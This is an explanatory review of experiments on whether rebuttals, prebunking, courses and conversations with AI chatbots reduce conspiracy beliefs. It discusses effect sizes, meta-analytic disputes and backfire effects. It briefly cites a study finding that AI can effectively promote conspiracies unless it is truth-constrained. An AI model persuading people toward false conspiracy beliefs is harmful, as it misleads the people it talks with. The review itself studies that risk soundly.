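# Do corrective messages change conspiracy believers' minds? Evidence on rebuttals, backfire, empathy, prebunking and AI conversations

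## What a conspiracy belief is and how a change in it is measured

A conspiracy theory is a claim that several actors secretly coordinated to bring about an outcome of public interest. Examples include the claims that NASA faked the Apollo moon landings and that the British secret service killed Diana, Princess of Wales. A conspiracy belief is a person's acceptance of such a claim, ranging from mild suspicion to certainty. Douglas and Sutton (2023) note in *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* that psychologists began to study these beliefs in earnest only about twenty years ago. Psychologists have mostly studied who holds them and why, and have run fewer experiments on whether a message can weaken them. For *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) searched the literature in June 2021 and found 13 articles with enough data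 to analyse, the earliest from 2013.

Douglas and Sutton's own definition also requires that the public does not accept that the plot took place. Al-Qaeda planned the attacks of September 11, 2001 in secret, but Douglas and Sutton do not count this as a conspiracy theory because the public generally acknowledges it. They do count the claim that Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, organised the attacks. The philosophical article *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* (2023) reports the objection that broader definitions turn the members of the 9/11 Commission into conspiracy theorists. Requiring that the public does not accept the plot avoids this problem. But Douglas and Sutton concede that nobody can say exactly how many people must accept a claim before it stops being a conspiracy theory.

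Neither definition requires a conspiracy theory to be false, and some prove true. The University of Northampton's *What do we mean when we say conspiracy theory* gives the example of the Nixon campaign and the Watergate break-in. Koper (2024) writes in *More than a theory* that philosophers are starting to agree that each theory should be judged on its own merits. As a class, the theories are still prone to error, because a secret plot leaves little evidence and because each additional conspirator or year makes it more likely that somebody talks. The theories that people bring to experiments are mostly false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran an automated fact-check on the theories their participants named and classed 91% as false and 2% as true. In such a study, a fall in belief nearly always brings a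 person closer to the facts, though a message that made people doubt every alleged plot would also make them doubt the real ones.

### How common the beliefs are

Estimates of how many people hold a conspiracy belief depend a good deal on the question asked. *Beyond the Fringe* (Change Research, 2025), a US polling firm's report on a survey of 1,590 registered voters, found that 42% thought fraud had stolen the 2020 presidential election, 41% thought the government had known of the September 11 attacks in advance, and 23% thought the Earth is flat. These figures combine "probably true" and "definitely true" answers, so they include people who only lean towards believing the claim.

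Many people choose "not sure" when a poll explicitly offers it. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, offers it in its regular survey, the *Reality Gap Index*. Prosecutors charged a man with trying to assassinate President Trump in an attack at the Washington Hilton in April 2026. In a NewsGuard poll of 1,000 adults that spring, 24% thought the attack was fake, 45% thought it was real and 32% were unsure (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Doubts about the attempts on Trump's life were concentrated among younger people and Democrats, according to Michigan Public's *New poll finds a majority of Americans unsure* (2026).

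General suspicion is more common than belief in most particular plots. In Echelon Insights and Foretell's *How Americans decide what's real* (2026), a survey of 2,015 adults, 48% agreed that the official version of major events is usually a cover story, though only 19% agreed strongly. Another 35% were neutral or unsure.

Surveys can give very different estimates of belief in the same conspiracy theory. Within a week of the July 2024 shooting at a Trump rally, about 11% of a representative US sample believed it was staged, according to figures cited in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen months later, 35% of voters surveyed by Change Research called the assassination attempt fake. Opinion may have changed in the meantime, but the two surveys also differed in whom they asked and how. Douglas and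 Sutton suspect that some questionnaires from the COVID-19 pandemic overstated belief because of the answer options they offered.

### Why researchers expected messages to fail

One reason is that a conspiracy theory already includes a group with the power and motive to hide the truth. A believer can therefore take evidence against the theory as part of the cover-up and, as O'Mahony and colleagues describe, treat the institutions that supply it as accomplices. If a believer thinks an official denial is equally likely whether or not the plot is real, the denial gives them no information, and a confidence of 80 out of 100 should stay at 80. By the same reasoning, evidence that plotters could not easily have faked could lower that confidence.

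The other reason is that the belief may satisfy a need. Douglas and Sutton group the motives for conspiracy belief into epistemic (a wish for knowledge and certainty), existential (a wish for safety and control) and social (a wish to think well of oneself and one's group). Party loyalty is one social motive. Republicans and Democrats in the United States each tend to suspect the other side of electoral fraud. A fact sheet doesn't remove the need that a belief satisfies, so the believer has a motive to ignore the facts.

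The evidence for this account is weaker than its popularity suggests. Most of it is correlational, and experiments that try to raise conspiracy belief by making people feel powerless have given inconsistent results. Even if we knew why people adopt a belief, we would not know whether evidence can change it afterwards. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed instead that past corrections failed because standard refutations do not address each believer's reasons, which vary, and because believers often know the theory's details better than their opponents do.

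Researchers have tested these expectations with several kinds of message. A rebuttal, or debunking, gives people evidence against a claim after they have heard or accepted it. Prebunking, or inoculation, warns people before they hear the claim and gives them a weakened example or a refutation. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, generates text in reply to text, so it can answer each participant's own reasons.

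### The standard experiment

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes the current design in full. For the second of two experiments, the researchers recruited 2,082 US adults through an online panel. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible, then gave the evidence or experiences that had led them to it. An LLM condensed each answer into one statement, which the participant rated before treatment from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers kept people who had named a real conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. After further checks on attention and data quality, 903 remained in the analysis.

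Each person then received one of three things at random: a conversation with an LLM that argued against the belief, a single written message from the LLM, or a control conversation about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Afterwards everyone rated the same statement again. Because assignment was random, the groups differed at the start only by chance, so the difference between their final ratings estimates the effect of the conversation or message.

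People who quit halfway can make this reasoning unreliable. In the conversation group, 5.1% left before the second rating, compared with 2.4% of the control group. If annoyed believers were the ones leaving, the remaining ratings would overstate the effect of the conversation. The researchers therefore recalculated the result as if nobody who left had changed their belief, and the effect fell from 13.1 points to 12.5.

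The last step is a follow-up survey, which the 2024 study ran after ten days and again after two months. It measures persistence, the share of the immediate change that remains. If a rating falls from 80 to 64 and is back up to 70 a month later, 10 of the 16 points remain, a persistence of about 63%. Few of the older studies provide evidence on persistence. Most of those in O'Mahony and colleagues' review measured belief only once, shortly after the message, so they also couldn't check whether the groups had started with similar levels of belief.

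### Three outcomes that can disagree

The rating in the experiment above measures the focal belief, the one theory that the participant names and the message addresses. Other researchers average a person's agreement with a list of well-known theories, such as the 15 in the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Index. Others use a scale of general conspiracy thinking, whose items name no particular event, such as the idea that small, unknown groups, not heads of state, control world politics.

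The choice of measure can change the apparent result several times over. In the first experiment of the 2024 study, the focal belief fell 16.8 points further in the treated group than in the control group, while the treated group's average on the 15-theory list fell by about 3 points. (These figures come from the accepted manuscript. The same three researchers have since deposited *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a data archive for a correction to the paper.) Most of the theories on the list never came up in the conversation, and participants who already rejected a theory had little belief in it to lose. Beliefs in different theories also correlate only weakly to moderately, as Douglas, Sutton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Engaging with conspiracy believers*, so a change in one may not carry over to another. General scales are even harder to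 move. More than half of the 48 comparisons that O'Mahony and colleagues collected used these scales as the outcome, which is one reason for caution in calling those older messages less effective than recent ones tested on the focal belief.

Doubting a theory is also different from accepting the official account. After the 2024 shooting, Costello, Rabb and colleagues found that a conversation with an LLM lowered people's belief in the theory they had described by about 7 points compared with an unrelated conversation. They detected no gain in trust in the official explanation, and suggest this was because no clear one existed yet.

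If the focal statement includes the participant's evidence, they may lower their rating only because they concede that one piece of evidence was bad. *Just the Facts* tested this by leaving such evidence out of the statement for some participants. Their ratings fell by 13.3 points, compared with 10.9 with the usual wording, so these concessions do not explain the effect.

### Reading the size of a change

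To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread:

d = (mean of control group − mean of treated group) / standard deviation

If the treated group ends 7 points lower and the standard deviation is 20, then d = 7/20 = 0.35. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

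The effect size d divides a difference in points by the standard deviation of the ratings, so the same difference gives a smaller d when ratings are more spread out. In the study of the 2024 shooting, a gap of 6.95 points in the belief people had put in their own words gave d = 0.38. A gap of 6.96 points on a fixed question about whether there was a cover-up gave only 0.27, because answers to that question varied more. Selecting believers also affects d, because requiring everyone to start at 50 or above narrows the spread of the initial ratings. In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. The average fall of 10.9 points gives d = 0.70 with the earlier figure, 0.44 with the later one and 0.54 with the average of the two, which is the value the researchers report.

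An average percentage reduction can also mislead because it doesn't show how many people stopped believing. If believers start at 80, a 20% average reduction could mean that all of them moved to 64, which is still on the "true" side of the scale, or that one in five dropped to zero and the rest did not change. Some researchers therefore also count how many people cross the midpoint. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, the conversation lowered the average from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had started above 50 ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

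### Three threats to the result

A demand effect is a change in answers that arises because participants guess what the researchers hope to find. Random assignment does not remove it, since only the treated group sees a message that reveals the aim. O'Mahony and colleagues recorded whether participants knew the purpose of each intervention. Participants knew it in 15 of the 48 comparisons and did not in 20, while the published accounts of the other 13 were unclear. To check for a demand effect, Costello and colleagues told some participants in *Just the Facts* beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If participants were only trying to please the researchers, the announcement should have made the fall in belief larger, but belief fell 9.1 points with the announcement and 10.9 without it. This result is reassuring but not decisive, because the experiment could reliably detect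 only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, and participants who resented the attempt to persuade them may have offset those who were eager to please.

Regression to the mean can lower belief ratings even when people receive no message. Any rating depends partly on chance, such as a passing mood or a careless move of the slider. When researchers select people for high ratings, they include some whose ratings were higher than usual by chance, and those people tend to give lower ratings the second time. A control group shows how large this drop is. In *Just the Facts*, ratings fell by 1.4 points in the control group and 14.6 in the conversation group, so regression to the mean can explain little of the effect. A study that rates only treated people before and after cannot separate regression to the mean from the effect of the message.

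The third threat is the composition of the sample. Suppose that one person in five believes a theory, and that a message lowers each believer's rating by 10 points but leaves everyone else's unchanged. The average across the whole sample falls by 2 points, which is d = 0.08 with a standard deviation of 25, close to no effect. If the same message is tested only on believers, with a standard deviation of 15, d is 0.67. Much of the older research used general samples, in which attitudes ranged from dismissive to moderately sympathetic, according to Douglas and Sutton. The recent experiments screen for believers and lose many recruits as a result. The first experiment in *Just the Facts* excluded 1,828 of 3,988 people from the analysis because they named no conspiracy theory.

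Screening can only select from the people who take part. Strong believers are probably fewer than public debate implies, they often distrust researchers, and there are signs that they form a separate cluster rather than just the upper end of a continuum. Some experimenters deliberately avoid committed believers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants for theories they were uncertain about, and average belief in those theories started at 55 out of 100. That suits a comparison of arguments for and against a theory, but a 12-point fall from 55 is a change among people who were already unsure.

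## Written factual rebuttals

A written rebuttal is a fixed text, such as a newspaper fact-check, a health agency leaflet or a page on an election office's website. Every reader gets the same words, so the writer has to guess which version of a claim readers have seen and why they find it convincing. Much of the research on written rebuttals covers false claims about vaccines, the climate or politics, and only part of it covers conspiracy theories. The broader research is still relevant because it includes some of the largest experiments and has shaped the advice on writing rebuttals.

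### How to build a rebuttal

*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide for people who correct misinformation, recommends a fixed order: state the fact, mention the false claim once, explain why it is wrong, and finish with the true explanation. Suppose one candidate's total jumps at three in the morning, and a rumour spreads that somebody smuggled fake ballots into the counting centre. The rebuttal would first say that the county counted its postal ballots last and reported them in a single batch. It would then mention the rumour and explain that the jump reflects when officials reported the votes, not when the ballots arrived. It would end with the counting schedule, which accounts for the jump without fraud. It would also cite the county's log and the observers' reports so that doubtful readers could check.

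Repeating the false claim once, directly before the correction, helps readers revise their belief. Repeating it further is risky because people tend to find familiar statements truer. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* says the alternative explanation should account for the same events as the false claim and be no more complicated. If the facts are too complicated to summarize briefly, it advises starting with why the claim is false.

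In a preregistered experiment, *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, readers believed a correction more when its source had expertise and integrity. This makes it harder to choose a source for conspiracy believers, who may regard the most expert institutions as part of the plot. The counting log in the example helps only if the reader trusts the county to keep it honestly.

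The order of the parts seems to matter less than whether they are included. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared several recommended formats in four experiments and found that the choice made little difference. Style can matter, though. In *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, Little and Sulik (2025) collected replies to the anti-evolution slogan "why are there still monkeys?" and showed them to Americans who accepted or denied evolution. Participants rated plain explanations of the error as clearer and more persuasive than witty analogies that copied the slogan's form. However, people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their own belief.

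### Why a false claim keeps some of its influence

People often keep reasoning from a false claim after accepting a correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. A reader of the ballot rebuttal might agree that nobody smuggled anything in but still cite that night a month later as a reason to distrust the county.

One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event in which each part explains another. A bare denial removes a part and leaves something unexplained, such as why the vote total jumped if there were no fake ballots. Many people prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one, which is why the handbook emphasizes giving an alternative explanation. Another explanation is that the original claim stays in memory alongside the correction, and people may later recall the claim without the correction.

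Researchers can measure a correction's effect by comparing three groups. Suppose people who haven't seen a claim rate their belief in it at 30 out of 100, people who have just read it rate theirs at 70, and people who have read both the claim and a correction rate theirs at 50. The correction has removed 20 points of belief, and 20 points of the claim's influence remain. For a famous conspiracy theory, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings, researchers can usually measure only the drop in belief, because almost all adults have already heard the claim.

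### Replies to opponents of vaccination

Philipp Schmid, a psychologist who studies science denial, has tested two kinds of rebuttal. Topic rebuttals give facts about the subject, while technique rebuttals expose the rhetorical trick in the opponent's argument. If an opponent of vaccination demands that a vaccine be 100% safe, a topic rebuttal describes the vaccine's safety record, and a technique rebuttal points out that no medical product, including aspirin, is 100% safe. Schmid's list of tricks also includes fake experts, selective evidence, false logic and allegations of conspiracy.

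In six online experiments from 2019, Schmid and a colleague presented a debate to 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. The debate was a radio programme in the first experiment and a written text in the others. Five experiments concerned vaccination against "dysomeria", a disease the researchers had invented, and one concerned action against climate change. Participants first heard or read the opponent of science, and then received, at random, a topic rebuttal, a technique rebuttal, both, or no reply. They rated their attitude and their intention to act before and after the debate.

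Both kinds of reply limited the damage. Compared with no reply, topic rebuttals made attitudes 0.21 standard deviations more favourable and intentions 0.33 more favourable. For technique rebuttals, both figures were 0.31. Combining the two was not reliably better than using one. US conservatives and people with little confidence in vaccines benefited most, and an unanswered opponent also influenced these groups most.

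Still, in five of the six experiments, the debate usually left people less favourable to science than before, even with a reply. The measurements also came immediately after the debate. And people who hear a bad argument about an invented disease have no existing belief about it to defend. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, a later series of experiments with the same invented disease, the researchers deliberately did not recruit science deniers because they expected them to be much less willing to change their minds. These experiments support replying in public for the sake of an audience, but they do not show that a reply would change a committed believer's mind.

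Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, simulated a social media debate and varied its tone. Their four experiments had 3,226 US participants and covered vaccination and genetically modified food. Most differences between hostile and neutral messages were smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, the smallest difference the researchers considered important. A hostile rebuttal still worked better than no rebuttal, although readers thought its writer less competent.

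### A course of facts about election fraud

The belief that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election is a harder test for rebuttals, because many Republicans hold it as part of their political identity. Short corrections had mostly failed to change it, as Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues describe in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*. In one experiment, fact-checks of Donald Trump's claims about 2020 did not raise Republicans' confidence in elections. In another, rebuttals corrected specific false claims about the 2022 race for governor of Arizona but did not change broader beliefs about fraud.

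Stagnaro and colleagues suspected that the earlier messages had been too short. They ran an experiment with 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 election. The treatment group worked through about 24 short lessons on election security and claims of fraud, with text, pictures, links to sources and an AI assistant for questions. The lessons also rebutted false claims popular among Democrats, such as the claim that Trump's campaign worked with Russian officials to alter vote tallies in 2016. The control group took an equally long course on the three branches of government. Both groups earned bonuses for correct answers to factual questions, and the researchers told them their opinions would not affect their pay.

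The researchers measured confidence on two scales from 0 to 100, one for US elections in general and one for the 2020 election. The table shows how much higher the treatment group scored than the control group, adjusted for scores before the course. "Sceptics" on each scale are people who started below its midpoint. The last column is the later gain divided by the first.

| Confidence in | Participants | Gain right after the course | Gain two weeks later | Share remaining |
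|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections in general | All | 9.6 points | 3.6 points | 38% |
| US elections in general | Sceptics | 14.7 points | 4.5 points | 30% |
| The 2020 election | All | 10.9 points | 3.4 points | 32% |
| The 2020 election | Sceptics | 15.2 points | 5.1 points | 33% |

The immediate effects are large by the usual standards, with d between 0.64 and 0.92. Participants in the treatment group also expected the coming election to be fairer (d = 0.51), although the lessons never discussed it. Those who did better on the final test of the lessons showed larger gains in confidence, a pattern that did not appear in the control group. This fits the idea that learning the facts caused the change, but it doesn't prove it, because the researchers could not randomly assign how well people learned.

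About two thirds of the effect had gone after two weeks, although the study's title calls it durable. The follow-up may understate what remained, because the researchers assumed that confidence had fallen back to its starting level in people who did not return. Trump had also won the election in the meantime, which may have raised confidence among Republicans in the control group.

The main doubt is about who took part. Stagnaro and colleagues removed 263 of 1,134 recruits before the experiment began, some because they did not want to take part in a long study, and paid the rest $8.85 on average. They acknowledge that they may have attracted people more open to new information than the average Republican voter. The experiment is good evidence that facts can shift a belief tied to party loyalty when people study those facts. Someone who scrolls past a fact-check sees far less information and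 has no reason to finish reading it.

### How fast the effect of a fact-check fades

The largest study of how the effects of fact-checks fade comes from Coppock and colleagues (2023), who ran eight experiments with 17,629 participants during the 2020 US election campaign. They tested 24 fact-checks of political claims and surveyed participants again a week later. For six of the fact-checks, they ran a third survey more than two weeks after the first. They reported that 66% of the initial effect on beliefs remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

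Both percentages were wrong. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections*, a list of eighteen corrections to that article, gives the share remaining after one week as 48.9%. Its estimate for the third survey is 34.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The published percentages came from an earlier draft with a different set of experiments. A copying mistake in the analysis code had also matched some surveys with the wrong answers. This produced the article's only statistical support for an effect lasting more than two weeks.

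At these rates, a fact-check that initially lowers a belief by 10 points would still lower it by about 5 points after a week. After more than two weeks, the best estimate would be 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 7.6 points. Individual fact-checks differed sharply from this average. Of the six in the third survey, five had a detectable effect at first, but only one still did at the end. It concerned a claim that Trump had said "Good" about the separation of migrant children from their parents. Its effect had hardly faded, and these data do not show why.

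After two weeks, 30% to 38% of the election course's effect remained, close to the 34% in Coppock's third survey. The comparison is loose because the topics and questions differed, but it gives no sign that the effects of two dozen lessons last longer than those of a short fact-check.

Fact-checks also changed beliefs much more than feelings. The corrected effect on how warmly participants felt towards the people and institutions in the claims was 0.8 points on average, about a thirteenth of the effect on beliefs. A person may accept that a politician did not do a particular thing but still think almost as badly of them.

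### Two reviews of messages against conspiracy beliefs

Two reviews of experiments on conspiracy beliefs seem to disagree about rebuttals. O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found counterarguments to be among the least effective methods. In the other review, Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, found that fact-checking made messages more effective.

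O'Mahony and colleagues calculated an effect size for each comparison where they could, but did not calculate an overall average. Belief changed in 21 of the 48 comparisons. The next table gives their main results, and positive numbers mean that belief fell. The last column uses their distinction between measures of belief in particular theories and measures of conspiracy thinking in general.

| Method | Effect size (d) | Measure |
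|---|---|---|
| Facts against the claim, given in advance | 1.31 | Particular |
| University course on pseudoscience | 1.07 | Particular |
| Explanation of the claim's faulty logic, given in advance | 0.91 | Particular |
| Exercises that make people resist persuasion | 0.30 to 0.56 | General |
| Tasks that encourage analytical thinking | 0.34 to 0.49 | Mostly general |
| Debunking text with motives and fallacies explained | 0.37 | General |
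| Debunking text alone | 0.29 | General |
| Rational counterarguments | 0.13 to 0.27 | General |
| Ridicule of believers | 0.11 to 0.20 | General |
| Appeals to empathy | 0.05 to 0.10 | General |
| Labelling a claim a "conspiracy theory" | −0.10 to 0.07 | Both |

The highest figures rest on little evidence. Both the 1.31 and the 0.91 come from a single article, and the benefit largely disappeared when participants were warned that somebody was about to try to influence them. The result for the three-month pseudoscience course also comes from one study. An ordinary course on research methods brought no significant change.

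The results for priming (putting people in a certain frame of mind before asking about their beliefs) need similar caution. Of 15 priming comparisons, 10 produced a significant change. All the tasks meant to prompt analytical thinking came from one article with four studies, and some of them consisted of reading text in a hard-to-read font. In that article, the font made people more likely to notice a trick question, which suggested that they were thinking harder, but later researchers failed to reproduce this effect. Attempts to make people feel more in control gave inconsistent results, and stories with a message had no significant effect. A few methods slightly raised belief in some comparisons, a possible sign of backfire.

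Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* combined 273 effect sizes from 56 samples totaling 27,996 participants. The average effect was g = 0.16, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples. That equals a 4-point fall in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 if the standard deviation is 25 points. Effects varied widely, and some messages appeared to strengthen conspiracy beliefs.

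Effects were larger when a message checked specific details, such as dates, numbers and quotations, and when it gave another explanation of the event. They were also larger when the questionnaire asked about the beliefs the message addressed, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. Ridicule and general lessons in scepticism tended to work less well. Students and younger people changed more than others, as did samples with fewer college graduates. People with moderate or high initial belief changed slightly more than people with low belief. Studies that used several questions found larger effects than those that used only one.

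According to Stasielowicz's model, a message that combines several of the favourable features could have an effect above 0.3. This prediction is based on differences between studies, which the features may not fully explain. For example, researchers who wrote detailed fact-checks may also have chosen different participants or theories that were easier to rebut.

The two reviews' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. O'Mahony and colleagues found effects between 0.13 and 0.37 for rational counterarguments and debunking texts, roughly the range from Stasielowicz's average to his prediction for a well-designed message. Rebuttals look weak in the earlier review mainly because two or three other results were so large.

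Both advance messages at the top of the table were tested on the particular belief they addressed, while all eight comparisons of ridicule, empathy, counterarguments and debunking texts used general measures of belief, which are harder to change. The ranking by O'Mahony and colleagues therefore cannot show that a warning works better than a rebuttal on the same belief.

The review's counterargument results also leave out two closely relevant comparisons, in which participants read arguments for a vaccine conspiracy and then arguments against it, as they would in a rebuttal. The review counted these as attempts to raise belief. Their results were inconsistent in any case, with effects of −0.39 and 0.31.

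How the studies were combined also made a difference. Counting significant results penalises small experiments. The plain debunking text had an effect of 0.29 but a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05, so it counts as a failure even though the effect is nearly twice Stasielowicz's average. A meta-analysis uses the size of each effect and gives more weight to precise estimates. Stasielowicz's model also allowed for the possibility that several effects may come from the same people. His search also covered later studies, and he had almost four times as many participants.

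His average of 0.16 combines fact-checks with ridicule, priming and lessons in scepticism. It depends on which methods researchers happened to test, so it is a poor estimate of what a good rebuttal does. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, raised a related problem when Scientific American asked her about the O'Mahony review. She said researchers define conspiracy belief in so many ways that it is very difficult to combine their data and generalise.

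Neither review can make up for weak experiments. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of possible demand effects. Studies with a higher risk did not report larger effects, which is mildly reassuring, but this check is weak because there were so few better studies to compare them with. Many experiments were also too small to detect modest effects reliably, and small studies are more likely to be published when chance has inflated their results.

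Stasielowicz's larger collection also has few follow-ups. If the effects of conspiracy rebuttals faded as fast as those of the fact-checks in Coppock's experiments, an effect of 0.30 would be about 0.15 after a week, but too few studies in either review measured belief again to test this.

### The dispute over corrections of science misinformation

Earlier meta-analyses found that corrections in general work fairly well. One by Nathan Walter and a colleague covered 65 studies with 23,604 participants and found a moderate effect, as PsyPost reported in 2018. But in 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk science misinformation were "on average, not successful". Their meta-analysis covered experiments with about 60,000 participants, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Research Identifies Factors That Make Correcting Misinformation About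 Science More Successful*.

Chan and Albarracín corrected their article after finding mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes, so readers will find two average effects cited. The original abstract gave d = 0.19 from 205 effect sizes in 74 studies, as quoted in *Corrections are Effective for Science Misinformation*, an early version of a critique. The final version, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025), quotes the corrected figure of d = 0.11 from 245 effect sizes in 75 studies. Neither average differs significantly from zero, and Chan and Albarracín's main conclusions stayed the same.

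The dispute is about what these averages contain. Chan and Albarracín combined two measurements. The correction effect, entered as a positive number, is how much belief a correction removes. The persistence effect, entered as a negative number, is how much of the false claim's influence remains afterward. In the earlier example, belief rose from 30 to 70 and a correction brought it down to 50, so the correction effect is +20 and the persistence effect is −20. Their average is zero, although the correction removed half of the claim's influence.

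In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025), who writes for the research-methods blog Data Colada, compares this to judging a diet. If someone wants to lose 10 pounds and loses 5, they have lost 5 pounds and fallen short by 5, but it would be wrong to average the two and conclude that the diet did nothing. When Simmons separated the two measurements in Chan and Albarracín's corrected data, the average correction effect was 0.48 and the average persistence effect was −0.39. The combined figure was slightly positive largely because the data contained more correction effects than persistence effects. With equal numbers of each, it would have been about 0.05.

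Butler and colleagues make the same objection, arguing that corrections appeared to fail because the meta-analysis pooled two different kinds of effect. They also worried about its influence, since by their count 35% of the papers that cited it used it as evidence that corrections of science misinformation have little or no effect.

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the combined figure as an answer to a different question. They wanted to know whether a correction debunks a false claim, by which they meant removing its influence, not just weakening it. On their scale, zero means that a correction removed as much influence as it left behind. Only 28% of the experiments supplied both measurements, so choosing one would also have meant discarding many studies. Their main aim, registered in advance, was to learn when corrections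 work better or worse, and for that they wanted as many effects as possible.

Their last reason was publication bias. The published correction effects seemed to lack studies in which corrections had failed, and the published persistence effects seemed to lack studies in which the false claim kept little influence. The combined set looked more balanced, but two opposite biases can produce that balance, so it is weak evidence that the combined average is sound.

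A negative result on this scale is also easy to misread, because a correction can produce one without backfiring in the usual sense of strengthening belief. Chan and Albarracín write that a negative value would signal backfire. But suppose a correction lowers belief from 70 to 54, while people who never met the claim stand at 30. The correction effect is +16, the persistence effect is −24, and their average is −4, even though the correction reduced belief by 16 points.

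The two sides report similar sizes for the correction effect. Chan and Albarracín put it at 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons got 0.48 from the same data with a different statistical model. Chan and Albarracín stress that their figure is well below the 1.14 to 1.33 that they and others found in 2017 for misinformation in general, and that it may be too high because of the missing failures. A small fall in a false belief may also not be enough to change what people do.

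Chan and Albarracín also disputed the count of misleading citations, accepting only 6 of the 52 papers (12%) that Butler and colleagues had examined. Much of the gap comes from different readings of the word "debunking". One paper they excluded called debunking "relatively ineffective", and another called it "rarely effective at best". Chan and Albarracín argued that such statements referred to the debunking effect as the meta-analysis defined it. Most readers would probably take them to mean that corrections do not work, so Butler and colleagues' complaint has force even if their count was too high.

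In a separate re-analysis, *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reran the original code and reproduced the main results, though some of their further checks came out differently. This did not settle the dispute, because rerunning the code can confirm the calculation but cannot show whether the two effects belong in one average. Despite the disagreement, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of the critics, both contributed to a consensus statement that appeared two weeks after the exchange, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025).

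Simmons doesn't want people to quote his own averages either, because he thinks the underlying studies differ too much for any average of them to mean much. He thinks readers should look at the individual experiments instead. The same objection applies to Stasielowicz's average of 0.16, but less severely, because that average doesn't subtract what a message failed to achieve from what it achieved.

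The dispute also affects how the two fields compare. In a 2024 version of his meta-analysis, Stasielowicz compared his average with 0.19 and suggested that science misinformation is about as hard to reduce as conspiracy beliefs. The proper counterpart to his average is the correction effect of 0.39, more than twice as large. Even that comparison is imperfect, because in some of the science experiments the researchers had introduced the false claim themselves shortly before correcting it, and people probably give up a new claim more easily than a conspiracy theory they have believed for years.

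## Whether corrections backfire

An average effect near zero can mean that a correction changed nobody's mind, or that it helped some readers and strengthened the false belief in others. A backfire effect occurs when a correction leaves people believing a false claim more than they would have without it. A false claim that merely keeps some of its influence after a correction does not count. If corrections often backfired, a health agency would do more harm by publishing one than by keeping quiet. For much of the 2010s, many journalists and researchers thought this was a serious risk.

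### Why a correction might strengthen a belief

The best-known explanation for backfire is that corrections can threaten a person's worldview. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) argue that people who read unwelcome evidence look for reasons to reject it. A supporter of the Iraq war who reads that Iraq had no banned weapons might recall how often Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors and how long he had to prepare for the invasion. Someone who argues back hard enough may finish with more reasons for the belief than they started with. On this account, corrections should backfire mainly among people whose politics favour the claim and who care about the issue. Nyhan and Reifler still expected that enough clear evidence would eventually change these people's minds.

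Another explanation for backfire is familiarity. A correction has to repeat the claim it corrects, and repetition can make a claim seem truer (the illusory truth effect). Someone who reads "the vaccine will not alter your DNA" may later remember a link between vaccines and altered DNA but forget the "not". This kind of backfire could affect anyone, whatever their politics. It should be most likely once memory of the correction has faded, and with claims readers had never heard before.

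Researchers also suspected that too many arguments could overload readers and make them return to a simple myth. *The Debunking Handbook 2020* calls this the overkill backfire effect. The handbook identifies only one study that tested the idea directly, and in that study a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduced false beliefs more.

### The experiments on Iraq's weapons

In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news article about a campaign speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also reported the CIA's conclusion that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons at the time of the invasion and no programme to produce them. All the students then rated their agreement with a single statement on a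 five-point scale: Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons before US forces arrived.

Among students who were not conservative, 22% agreed with the statement when they saw no correction, compared with 13% when they saw one. Among conservatives, agreement was 32% without the correction and 64% with it.

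The experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the result depended on a handful of answers. The statement may also have made it easy to accept the correction without giving up the belief. A reader who still trusted Bush could take the news that investigators had found no weapons as a reason to think somebody had hidden them.

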